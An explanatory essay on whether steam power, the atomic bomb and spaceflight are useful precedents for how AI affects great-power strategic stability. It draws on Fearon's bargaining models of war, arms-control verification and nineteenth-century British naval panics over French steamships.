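# Steam power, the atomic bomb and spaceflight as precedents for AI and strategic stability

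## What is being compared, and what is strategic stability?

Governments, investors and scholars trying to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect relations between the great powers often start from an earlier technology. Steam power, the atomic bomb and spaceflight are common choices. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) mentions electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other comparisons in circulation, and judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed.

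### The comparisons in public use

Steam tends to be one of several technologies to which AI is compared. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China's president, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, listed the steam engine, which he said "heralded the industrial civilization", then electricity, the internet and AI. A better-known version mentions only electricity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity", which *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces to a speech he gave at Stanford in 2017. The slogan makes the fairly mild claim that AI will spread everywhere and change how everyone works, without implying that anyone in particular will win.

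In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made its first recommendation that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description implies a much more capable system than the first, and is closer to what other writers call superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task).

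The commission's proposals under that heading were more modest than the name suggests. It wanted multi-year contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority mark in the American system for defence supplies. The label has lasted. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

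Talk of a space race is about both winning and being caught unprepared. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says America is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it, "Just like we won the space race". The plan also promises "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. These two comparisons fit together poorly because a race to the Moon has a finish line and the Industrial Revolution had none.

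The other half of the space comparison is the "Sputnik moment", when a country learns that a rival is further along than it had thought. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, which caused general alarm in America. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that seemed to rival the best American ones. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the episode was in some ways a bigger deal than the original, since DeepSeek was a private company and few people in 1957 had thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, replied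 that the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. A year later, Siegler, in *DeepSought*, concluded that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered", though he allowed that it was something of a wake-up call.

### Three technologies of different kinds

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water and uses the pressure of the steam to drive a piston or, in later designs, a turbine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical piston engine in 1712, to pump water out of a mine in the English Midlands. James Watt patented a design that used far less fuel in 1769, and over the next decades engineers adapted it to turn machinery, so mills no longer needed a river. Commercial steamboats followed in 1807, and in 1830 a steam railway began to carry passengers between Liverpool and Manchester. The first purpose-built steam battleships came only around 1850, about 140 years after Newcomen's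 engine.

Steam is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Ding and Dafoe, who take the concept from economic history, define it fairly strictly. To count as spreading, a technology must have many kinds of use as well as many users. Screws are used in almost every industry, but only to fasten things together, so they don't qualify. Prompting further inventions means that the full benefit arrives only after other technologies have adapted to the new one. For example, factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt their plants so that every machine had its own motor.

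An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered this splitting, called fission, in 1938. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. During the 1950s both countries developed hydrogen bombs, which could be hundreds of times more powerful, and by the end of the decade they were fitting them to missiles that could reach another continent in about half an hour. Fission has other uses, mainly in power stations, but the comparison here is with the weapon alone, which Ding and Dafoe class with the aircraft carrier as a narrow technology.

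Spaceflight grew out of those missiles. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the R-7, which Soviet engineers had designed to deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. The satellite weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep over the radio (Rampell 2025, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*). Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and American astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. Over the same years, other satellites began to photograph military sites, relay telephone calls, watch the weather and help submarines fix their position. Because these uses share little besides a launcher, spaceflight is better described as a family of uses than as one invention. It is probably not a general-purpose technology by the criteria of Ding and Dafoe, who exclude aircraft on similar grounds.

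They think AI plausibly belongs with steam and electricity, but that does not settle which precedent is most useful for questions of war and peace. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose advances have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have, and they cite the steamship and the telegraph. But they suggest that the closest historical parallel is the first years of the Cold War, when a whole set of new technologies, including the atomic bomb, forced governments to rethink security from the beginning.

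### Strategic stability

Strategic stability combines crisis stability, where rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis, with arms-race stability, where they have little incentive to build up arms out of fear of each other.

An invented example shows how both depend on the weapons. Suppose two rivals each keep all their nuclear bombers on ten airfields, and each has enough missiles to hit all ten. Whoever fires first destroys most of the other's force and so loses only ten million people in return, while a country that is hit first loses a hundred million. A government that counts only its own losses then does better to fire as soon as it puts the chance of an enemy attack above one in ten, even if it would much prefer that nobody fired. If the weapons are instead on submarines that no one can find, a country loses a hundred million people whether it fires first or is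 hit first, so no suspicion short of certainty makes an attack worthwhile. Both sides then have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

The submarines also reduce the pressure to race for more weapons. If one side buys fifty more missiles, the other can ignore them, because they still cannot hit its submarines. If it relied on the bombers at airfields instead, each purchase would give it a reason to buy more weapons of its own.

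The idea of strategic stability dates from the late 1950s. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, traces it through the career of Thomas Schelling, the American economist usually credited with it. Schelling pointed to the Gaither report of 1957, a government committee's assessment of the danger of a Soviet nuclear attack, and to the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack. He also acknowledged a debt to Albert Wohlstetter's essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Historians still disagree about whether Schelling, Wohlstetter or their colleague Bernard Brodie had the idea first. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which argued that both superpowers were to some extent trapped by their own military technology and might stumble into a war that neither wanted.

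The remedy was for each side to remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. By this logic, missile defences are destabilising, because a country that feels safe behind them might be readier to attack. Soviet officials found this argument bizarre, according to Gavin, but it was arguably the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty in which the two governments limited their missile defences.

### What rivals know of each other

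The case of the airfields depends entirely on what the rivals believe. A hidden submarine fleet deters only a rival who knows that the fleet exists and that he cannot find it. Mutual knowledge here means what rival states know about each other's forces, programmes and intentions. (Game theorists use the term more narrowly, for any fact that every player knows.) Common knowledge is stronger, because each side knows something, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

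The difference can matter in a crisis. Suppose country A secretly learns to track country B's submarines, and B's spies find out. Both governments now know that B's fleet is exposed, but A does not know that B knows. A therefore expects B to do nothing, while B has a strong reason to fire before it loses its submarines. If B protested in public, the exposure would become common knowledge. B's fleet would be no safer, but A could take B's fear into account, and the two could bargain. The trouble began when A learned more about B. Better information can help keep the peace, but it can equally help a country choose targets.

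### Arguing from the past

Schelling recalled late in life that "We all knew what was meant by stability", but the nuclear scholar James Acton, whom Gavin quotes, found that its proponents had never settled on one definition. Gavin also questions whether stability is the right aim. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and other allies against a larger Soviet army, and the promise was credible only if it might use nuclear weapons first. If it had fully accepted its own vulnerability, the allies might have wanted bombs of their own. Schelling himself was drawn to both stability and the defence of allies. In July 1961, the year of his book with Halperin, he advised President Kennedy that any nuclear weapons used in a fight over Berlin should be used to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a wider war, which is close to the opposite of stabilising.

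Gavin adds that the superpowers reached their understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear arms, and that relations soured after the treaties of 1972 had supposedly brought stability. Both governments kept within the agreed numbers but began a costlier race to improve the quality of their weapons. This is good evidence that a stable balance does not produce friendly relations. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that such a balance removes a reason to strike first. Gavin does not say that stability caused relations to sour.

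Gavin's most awkward point concerns the origins of the theory of strategic stability, which was itself partly an argument from analogy, and perhaps from bad analogies. Strategists of the 1950s based much of their picture of war on two memories: the summer of 1914, when mobilisation timetables seemed to force Europe into a war that nobody wanted, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which seemed to come without warning. Most historians, according to Gavin, now attribute the war of 1914 to deliberate political choices, and American demands on Japan had made war very likely well before the attack.

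Such an argument has a simple form: an earlier case had certain features and a certain outcome, the present case has those features, so it will have that outcome too. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which earlier case is chosen. Ding and Dafoe start from electricity and expect the military effects of AI to be broad and slow, and to favour countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on. Someone who started from the Manhattan Project would naturally expect a single prize that goes to whoever gets there first.

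The number of similarities doesn't settle which precedent fits AI best, because the shared features must be the ones that caused the outcome. For example, someone might argue that rivalry over AI will settle into mutual deterrence, as rivalry over the bomb did, because both technologies could provide great military power and frighten the people who build them. But both features were present in 1945, when only one country had the bomb and there was no mutual deterrence. Deterrence came later, with weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, so anyone making this argument has to explain why AI would give both rivals an equivalent.

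## How can a new technology make war between rivals more or less likely?

Identifying which features of a technology lead to war or peace requires some idea of why states fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments would fight rather than settle when both know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth. Whatever division of land or influence the fighting produces, they could agree on the same division without fighting and both be better off.

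### Why rivals fail to settle

In Fearon's illustration, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Changing the odds doesn't remove this range of acceptable deals. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would value war at $70, so it would hold out for more than $70, and its rival would do better to give way than to fight. A technology that makes one side stronger should therefore change the terms of the peace, but something else is needed to cause a war. The lack of a world government doesn't explain why states fight, because they are also free to settle without one. Leaders' belief that they would gain more than the war would cost doesn't explain it either, because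 a deal would have gained them more.

Fearon finds two satisfactory answers. The first is private information, which one government has and the other lacks. If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same odds, so a disagreement this wide must come from facts they don't share, such as the quality of a weapon or the public's willingness to bear a long war. Neither government can rely on what the other tells it about these facts, because a weak state has as much reason as a strong one to claim strength.

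Fearon's cases include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians held Japan's army in contempt, perhaps partly because it had deliberately concealed its strength. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged it more accurately. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, since Russia would then have prepared. The owner of a secret new weapon faces much the same problem, since revealing it to deter a rival may help the rival counter it.

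A commitment problem can also lead to war, even when neither side has secrets. It arises when a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Both sides may agree on today's odds of winning and on how they will shift. The declining state would accept a fair share if it could keep that share for good, but no court can enforce such a deal, and its rival will ask for more once it is stronger. The declining state may then start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

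Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no one to attack it. He applies this to the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil could have driven up the price. He also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That is a sweeping judgement about motives, but if it is even half right, the mechanism is common.

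Fearon allowed for a third possible explanation for war, that some prizes can't be divided, like a throne that two princes claim. He thought this explanation weak, because states can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to another one or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Rivals could, for instance, draw lots for the prize if they could trust the loser to respect the result. This argument bears on any technology that people describe as a prize only one country can win.

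### Fear of a first strike

Preventive war differs from pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to. Schelling thought such beliefs could reinforce each other, and he called the process the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In the example of the two rivals with their bombers on ten airfields, each government does better to attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 10 per cent. Suppose one government sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival is simply bent on war, which isn't enough to make it attack. But the rival's airfields are exposed too, and the government sees a further 6 per cent chance that the rival will attack out of fear. The total is now 11 per cent, so it attacks. The rival can do the same sum, which gives it more reason to fear an attack than it had before.

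Theorists disagree about whether two rational governments that both prefer peace could still go to war. Robert Powell argued in 1989 that they could not. Fearon, who reports Powell's objection, thinks it far-fetched that two such states would fail to reach peace if their only problem were to coordinate. But reassurance is harder when there is a small chance that the rival wants war, because a government planning a surprise attack would also claim to want peace.

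Fearon prefers an example in which neither side misunderstands the other. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to stop them, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.6, so each state needs at least 0.6 of the prize to leave the other in peace, and they can't both have it. If war costs each side 0.3 instead, each needs only 0.4 and a deal is possible. In general, no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs. Here that advantage is 0.4, the difference between a state's 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first and its 0.3 chance if it is attacked first.

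Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other causes of war more likely to lead to fighting. He also argues that some offensive technologies may make war less attractive to states that care most about survival, because they make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely.

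### How far must a state fall?

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause preventive war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war this year holds the prize in both. The declining state would win a war with probability q₁ this year and q₂ next year, and fighting costs it c in either year. War now is therefore worth 2q₁ − c to that state.

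To buy peace, the most the rising state can offer is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. It can't bind itself for next year, when it will offer only just enough to stop the declining state from fighting, which is q₂ − c. Peace is worth at most 1 + q₂ − c, so the declining state prefers war now when

2q₁ − q₂ > 1.

The cost of fighting, c, cancels out because the declining state bears it whether it fights now or waits. If it waits, it has to accept terms that are worse by the same amount.

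Suppose the declining state's chances are now 0.7 (q₁ = 0.7). If they will fall to 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the state goes to war. If they will fall only to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.9 and a settlement exists.

If c is 0.1 for both states in the case of the larger fall, war now is worth 1.3 to the declining state and 0.5 to the rising state. Both would do better if the declining state took the whole prize this year and 0.4 of it next year, which would give them 1.4 and 0.6. But both know that next year the rising state will need to leave the declining state only 0.1, so the declining state can expect at most 1.1 from peace, less than it would get from war now.

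The cost of war matters again once c is greater than q₂. A declining state that would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting next year will accept a share of zero, and the rising state can't push it any lower. War now is then worthwhile only if 2q₁ − c is more than 1. If q₁ is 0.7, a war that costs more than 0.4 isn't worth starting, however far the declining state is about to fall. The certainty of nuclear retaliation can therefore remove the motive for preventive war as well as for surprise attack. This is one reason why Americans who urged preventive war against the Soviet Union did so mostly between 1945 and 1953.

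Two years is a short horizon, and a longer one makes war easier to provoke. If a war now decided ten years, a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would be enough. Fighting at once would be worth 7 − c, while one year of the whole prize followed by nine from the weaker position would be worth 6.85 − c. Fearon's own version has no last year. His states discount each year's gains by a factor δ, a number below 1, and war follows when

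δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning, before and after the shift. The cost stays in his formula because there is some value in putting it off, but patient states hardly count it. With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is a hundredth of c.

Fearon deliberately excludes leaders who misjudge the odds and leaders who leave the costs of war to their soldiers and citizens. His model also has no allies and assumes that victory is decisive, whereas a real attack on a weapons programme might only delay it. The rising state in the model cannot slow its own growth, though Fearon points out that it might want to, since giving away some of its new strength could save it from attack. He sees the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

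*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On this view, these models can show that a shift in power is dangerous, but they can't predict which crisis will end in war.

### Attacking on suspicion

So far the declining state has known what is coming, but it may be unsure whether its rival has the technology. With probability r the rival has it and q₂ will be 0.2. Otherwise q₂ will stay at 0.7. The declining state's chances next year are then 0.7 − 0.5r on average, which makes the left-hand side of the condition 0.7 + 0.5r. If r is above 0.6, this is more than 1 and no concession this year is enough.

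If the probability that the rival has the technology, r, is 0.7, the declining state attacks, despite a 30% chance that the rival lacks it and the two could easily have settled. The rival can deny having the technology, but this isn't convincing because a rival that had it would also deny it.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. They observe that scholars usually attribute such shifts to unplanned economic growth and regard them as sufficient for preventive war. Debs and Monteiro find that if rivals could see investment decisions perfectly, there would be peace, because the threat of preventive war would deter the investment. When an investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know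 this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

With the same numbers and c at 0.1 for both sides, a rival is tempted to build the technology in secret. If it stays without the technology and bargains as hard as it can, it gets 0.3 of the prize this year and 0.4 next year, for a total of 0.7. If it builds openly, the declining state attacks, and the rival expects only 0.5 from the war. If it builds in secret and nobody suspects, it gets 0.3 this year and 0.9 next year, for a total of 1.2 minus the cost of the technology. Because the rival can gain from building only if it hides the work, the declining state has reason to suspect even a rival that looks harmless.

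This peace depends on a believable threat of war and doesn't require trust. When war would be very destructive, the threat may not be believable. In the example, a declining state that would lose more than 0.4 by fighting has no motive to attack, so it can't deter its rival from building, and the rival can arm openly.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because the inspections needed to verify a deal also expose military weaknesses. Someone who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns where the base is weak and how to attack it. This helps explain why states forgo the enormous savings arms control could bring, in a world that spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and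 Vaynman think this isn't enough, because a state with nothing to hide could let the other side look wherever it needs to.

A treaty is workable only if inspection reveals enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The worked example can show how inspections could lead to war. Suppose inspectors establish that the rival doesn't have the technology, so q₂ stays at 0.7. They also learn where its forces are, which raises the other side's chance of winning this year, q₁, from 0.7 to 0.9 until the rival can move them. Now 2q₁ − q₂ is 1.1, and war follows even though the rival has been shown not to have the technology, because its enemy has a reason to attack before the information goes out of date.

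Coe and Vaynman trace this trade-off between transparency and security through three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because, they argue, Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow it, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that the weapons programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it wanted proof that Germany remained militarily weaker. The most successful agreement of those years limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered only weapons that each could monitor for itself.

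These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, according to Coe and Vaynman, so the argument doesn't depend on minor cases. It is less clear that the trade-off was the most important factor in each. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the sensible point that rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before verifying it becomes a problem.

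Coe and Vaynman's model allows for treaties without inspection. A state will keep to one if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would then lose, exceeds its expected gain from cheating. Technology for watching from a distance raises the chance of detection without letting anyone onto a base, so it can make new treaties possible. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines a different difficulty, which arises when a technology has valuable civilian uses and governments want to restrain its military use without giving those up.

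### Gradual and abrupt gains from AI

Pruet and colleagues use similar reasoning in their paper for OpenAI, which describes a scenario with two nations. One nation leads in AI capabilities that matter for strategic advantage, and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other is permanently behind, and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the lagging nation has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could live with the results of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and quickly brings a decisive advantage, the lagging nation may expect to suffer more from waiting than from a war. Pruet and colleagues place "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas such as cyber-security, between these two cases. They expect the leader to want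 to keep its lead regardless, because AI has benefits beyond defence.

They call the attack pre-emptive, but it is closer to preventive war, since the nation that is behind fears a weaker position later rather than an imminent strike. Their two cases correspond fairly well to the falls from 0.7 to 0.5, where a settlement exists, and from 0.7 to 0.2, where none does. They give no numbers, though, and the worked example suggests gradual gains are safe only under some conditions. Even a small fall can cause a war if its effects will last for many years. Pruet and colleagues suggest one such condition when they say a nation is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to develop a response.

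Abrupt gains don't always make war attractive. In the two-year example, a state with no better than an even chance of winning never prefers war to holding the whole prize for one year, whatever happens in the second. To have reason to attack the leader, a nation that is behind in AI would need to be strong in other ways, expect its weaker position to last for a long time, or have a way to stop the leader that is less destructive than war, such as sabotage.

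The scenario also assumes that the trailing nation knows which case it is in. Elsewhere in the paper, Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. The trailing nation would then have to act on its estimate of r.

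## What did steam power change between rival states?

A sailing ship cannot head straight into the wind or move in a calm. Before steam, an invasion fleet might wait in harbour for weeks for the right weather, and the people it threatened knew roughly which winds could bring it. A steamer could leave on a chosen night and arrive more or less on time, but it depended on coal. Early marine engines burned so much coal that warships kept their masts and sails for long passages, and most navies gave these up only in the last decades of the nineteenth century.

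On land, steam railways let states move armies faster and supply them better. An army on foot covered about fifteen miles a day, which even a slow troop train could cover in an hour. The same line could then keep delivering food and ammunition, as long as nobody cut it.

Steam therefore shortened the warning a country could expect before an attack. How much this mattered depended on what the country had relied on for safety, and Britain had relied on the sea.

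### A bridge across the Channel

On 30 July 1845 Lord Palmerston, a former foreign secretary then in opposition, warned the House of Commons that the Channel was no longer a barrier because steam had made it "nothing more than a river passable by a steam bridge". That February, The Spectator's *Our Steam Navy* had already claimed that steam navigation had ended Britain's insular character, and that the sea was better than a railway for moving troops. An enemy could stop a railway by breaking it at one point but could not block the sea that way, it argued, so a squadron might threaten Inverness one day and Hull the next.

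Palmerston supported his claim by comparing the two countries' forces. France had 340,000 regular soldiers, and enough steamers to carry 30,000 men from harbours a few hours from the English coast. Britain had fewer than 50,000 regulars at home, 20,000 of them in Ireland, and would need time to gather the rest. He conceded that relations with France were friendly, but he worried that a quarrel might start anywhere in the world, and that British ministers couldn't negotiate as equals if a French army could land before they were ready. In terms of Fearon's model, he thought steam had worsened the deal Britain could expect in peacetime, even if France never invaded.

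His remedy was to revive the militia, a part-time force chosen by ballot. He thought Britain could have 50,000 militiamen under arms within a fortnight, for about £40,000 to hold the ballot and £90,000 to train the men. He distinguished this from arming to attack, which he thought would frighten other countries into arming and tempt the country that did it to use its new strength.

The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, replied that he totally disagreed that Britain was weak, but that it would be indiscreet to give the facts behind his opinion. This is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. Peel may have had good evidence, but he couldn't use it to calm his own side without also revealing it to the French. He said he would be "exceedingly sorry to see a race run between great Powers", but he also pointed out that his government had just added £1.1 million to its navy and ordnance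 estimates.

The French had done little to hide their steam programme. In a debate that June, recorded in Hansard as *Maritime Defences*, a speaker cited a "very clever pamphlet" on the French steam navy by the Prince de Joinville, a naval officer and son of the French king. He also listed the basins and docks that the French had built for steamers at St Malo and Cherbourg, which were visible from passing boats. A dock for repairing steamers is as useful for protecting trade as for preparing an invasion, but the speaker took these works as a reason for alarm.

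### Cobden's three panics

The free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden thought the whole series of alarms was a delusion. In his 1862 pamphlet *The three panics*, he dated them to 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61, and argued that British alarmists had repeatedly overcounted French ships. O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, starts the series earlier, with a scare in 1844–45, which would include Palmerston's speech.

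The first panic Cobden described grew when a letter from the Duke of Wellington about the weakness of Britain's defences reached the newspapers. It faded after a revolution removed the French king in February 1848. The second followed Louis Napoleon's coup in December 1851. He was a nephew of the first Napoleon and made himself emperor a year later. In February 1852 the British government proposed a militia with up to 28 days' training in the first year, at an estimated cost of £200,000. According to a report reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, Palmerston's speech was "an unconditional advocacy" of the need for some such measure. Days later he won a vote on an amendment to make the force national, and the government fell.

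The third panic came in 1859, when France defeated Austria in Italy and was building a new kind of warship. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament told the Commons in July that he shared the public's fears and was grateful to the press for its warnings.

By then both navies had adopted steam battleships and were starting to add iron armour. France launched the *Napoléon*, a battleship designed from the start for a steam engine and a screw propeller, in 1850, and Britain launched the *Agamemnon* in 1852. Both countries also fitted engines to their existing sailing battleships. In November 1859 France launched the *Gloire*, a wooden steamer with iron armour on its sides. Britain responded with the *Warrior*, launched in December 1860, which was larger and faster and had an iron hull. France lacked the industry to build such hulls in quantity, which fits Ding and Dafoe's expectation that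 a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them.

Each new type of ship reduced the value of the older ones, and Britain owned the most older ones. A rival could therefore erase much of Britain's large lead in sailing battleships by moving first to the next type. Some people took this argument too far. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate ironclad destroyed two wooden warships in Virginia, and the shipbuilder John Scott Russell published a pamphlet whose title described England as being "without a Fleet". A reply from that year, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, pointed out that the American ships had been lying at anchor and that the existing British navy could still "deliver some stout blows". Armoured ships did replace wooden ones, but a fleet can still win a war in the years before it becomes obsolete.

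Cobden was probably right about French intentions. A hostile review in The Spectator in April 1862 called his pamphlet "entirely beside the mark" but accepted that all three panics had been unfounded and that neither French ruler had meant to invade. Events also support him. Britain and France were allies against Russia in the Crimean War within about a year of the second panic, and they signed a commercial treaty in 1860, during the third. Cobden had negotiated that treaty himself, so he was not a neutral witness.

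Cobden is less convincing about ships, at least for the third panic. By the late 1850s France had roughly as many steam battleships in service as Britain, and it had ordered seagoing ironclads first. Some alarmists did inflate the French numbers, but Britain's lead really had shrunk. An accurate count would not have answered Palmerston either, since his argument never depended on French hostility. The weakness of his argument is that if friendly relations count for nothing, every improvement in a neighbour's navy is a reason for alarm.

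O'Shea writes mainly about three later naval scares, in 1884, 1888 and 1893, and thinks it more useful to ask how people used a scare than whether it was objectively justified. Each led to a massive peacetime shipbuilding programme, and the last forced out the prime minister, William Gladstone, who opposed the spending. O'Shea doesn't think any one group was united or powerful enough to have manufactured the scares. Naval officers had no experience of a major war between modern fleets from which to judge how many ships were enough, and they settled on the "two-power standard", under which the Royal Navy had to match the next two strongest navies combined. The public adopted it as a simple yardstick. In practice, British spending then depended on what the British believed about two foreign navies.

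None of the scares of 1845–61 led to war, although many well-informed people believed steam had exposed Britain to invasion. One likely reason is that Britain, unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, had the money and shipyards to restore its lead, and doing so cost much less than attacking France would have.

### Coal and distant coasts

Steam made a larger difference where only one side had it. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer built for the East India Company, reached the coast of China in late 1840, during the First Opium War. It was flat-bottomed and drew only about six feet of water, so it could cross shallows and go up rivers where a sailing warship would have run aground. Steamers also towed large sailing ships against wind and current, and in the summer of 1842 they helped bring a British fleet up the Yangtze to Nanjing. There the fleet could block the waterways that carried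 grain to Beijing, and the Chinese government accepted British terms.

Officials in Beijing had little basis for predicting what such a ship could do, because they had long experience of European strength at sea but not of European warships far inland. Each side could therefore sincerely expect to do well until the fighting showed which was right. The quarrel was over opium and trade, and Britain already had much the stronger navy, so steam alone does not explain the war. Steam mainly increased what that navy could threaten.

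The need for coal shaped rivalry between the great powers more than the new access to rivers did. A sailing fleet needed only food and water to cross an ocean, but a steam fleet also had to refuel along the way, so ports that had been of minor interest became valuable. Britain took Aden in 1839 and Hong Kong in the First Opium War. Together with Gibraltar, the Cape and Singapore, they eventually formed a chain of coaling stations that no rival could match.

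A country without a chain of coaling stations depended on other countries' willingness to supply it. In 1904 Russia sent its Baltic fleet around Africa to fight Japan. Britain, Japan's ally, would not supply the fleet, and most neutral ports were wary of doing so. The Russians took on coal from German merchant ships, often in open anchorages, and piled it on the decks because they could not be sure of the next delivery. The voyage took about seven months, and the Japanese destroyed the fleet within two days of meeting it at Tsushima.

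Coal also made fleets easier to follow. A rival who knew how much coal a squadron carried and how fast the ships burned it could work out where they would have to stop. Coaling stations were also fixed targets, and a navy that depended on them had to spend money defending them. The scare of 1884 began with press articles on "the truth about the Navy", and O'Shea notes that there was a sequel on the truth about coaling stations.

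### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, a large army ate what it found along its route and starved if it stayed in one place too long. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives this as one reason Napoleon's armies moved so quickly. An army of a million men would soon have stripped any countryside bare.

Onorato and his colleagues set out to measure how much railways changed the size of armies. Using figures on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, they compared wartime forces before and after 1859, when France became the first power to make significant use of railways in a campaign. After that date wartime forces were on average about two million men larger. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged only 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, rose by about two percentage points. The researchers found no comparable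 rise after 1789, although many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution and its idea of a nation in arms.

Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, as Onorato and colleagues acknowledge, because so much else changed around the same time. The telegraph let commanders control larger forces, and breech-loading rifles made larger forces more useful. The effect also appears to have been slow. Across the nineteenth century, countries at war had an average of 1.7 per cent of their people under arms, about the same as in the previous two centuries. The average doubled to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth century, mostly because of the two world wars, the first of which began 55 years after the French campaign.

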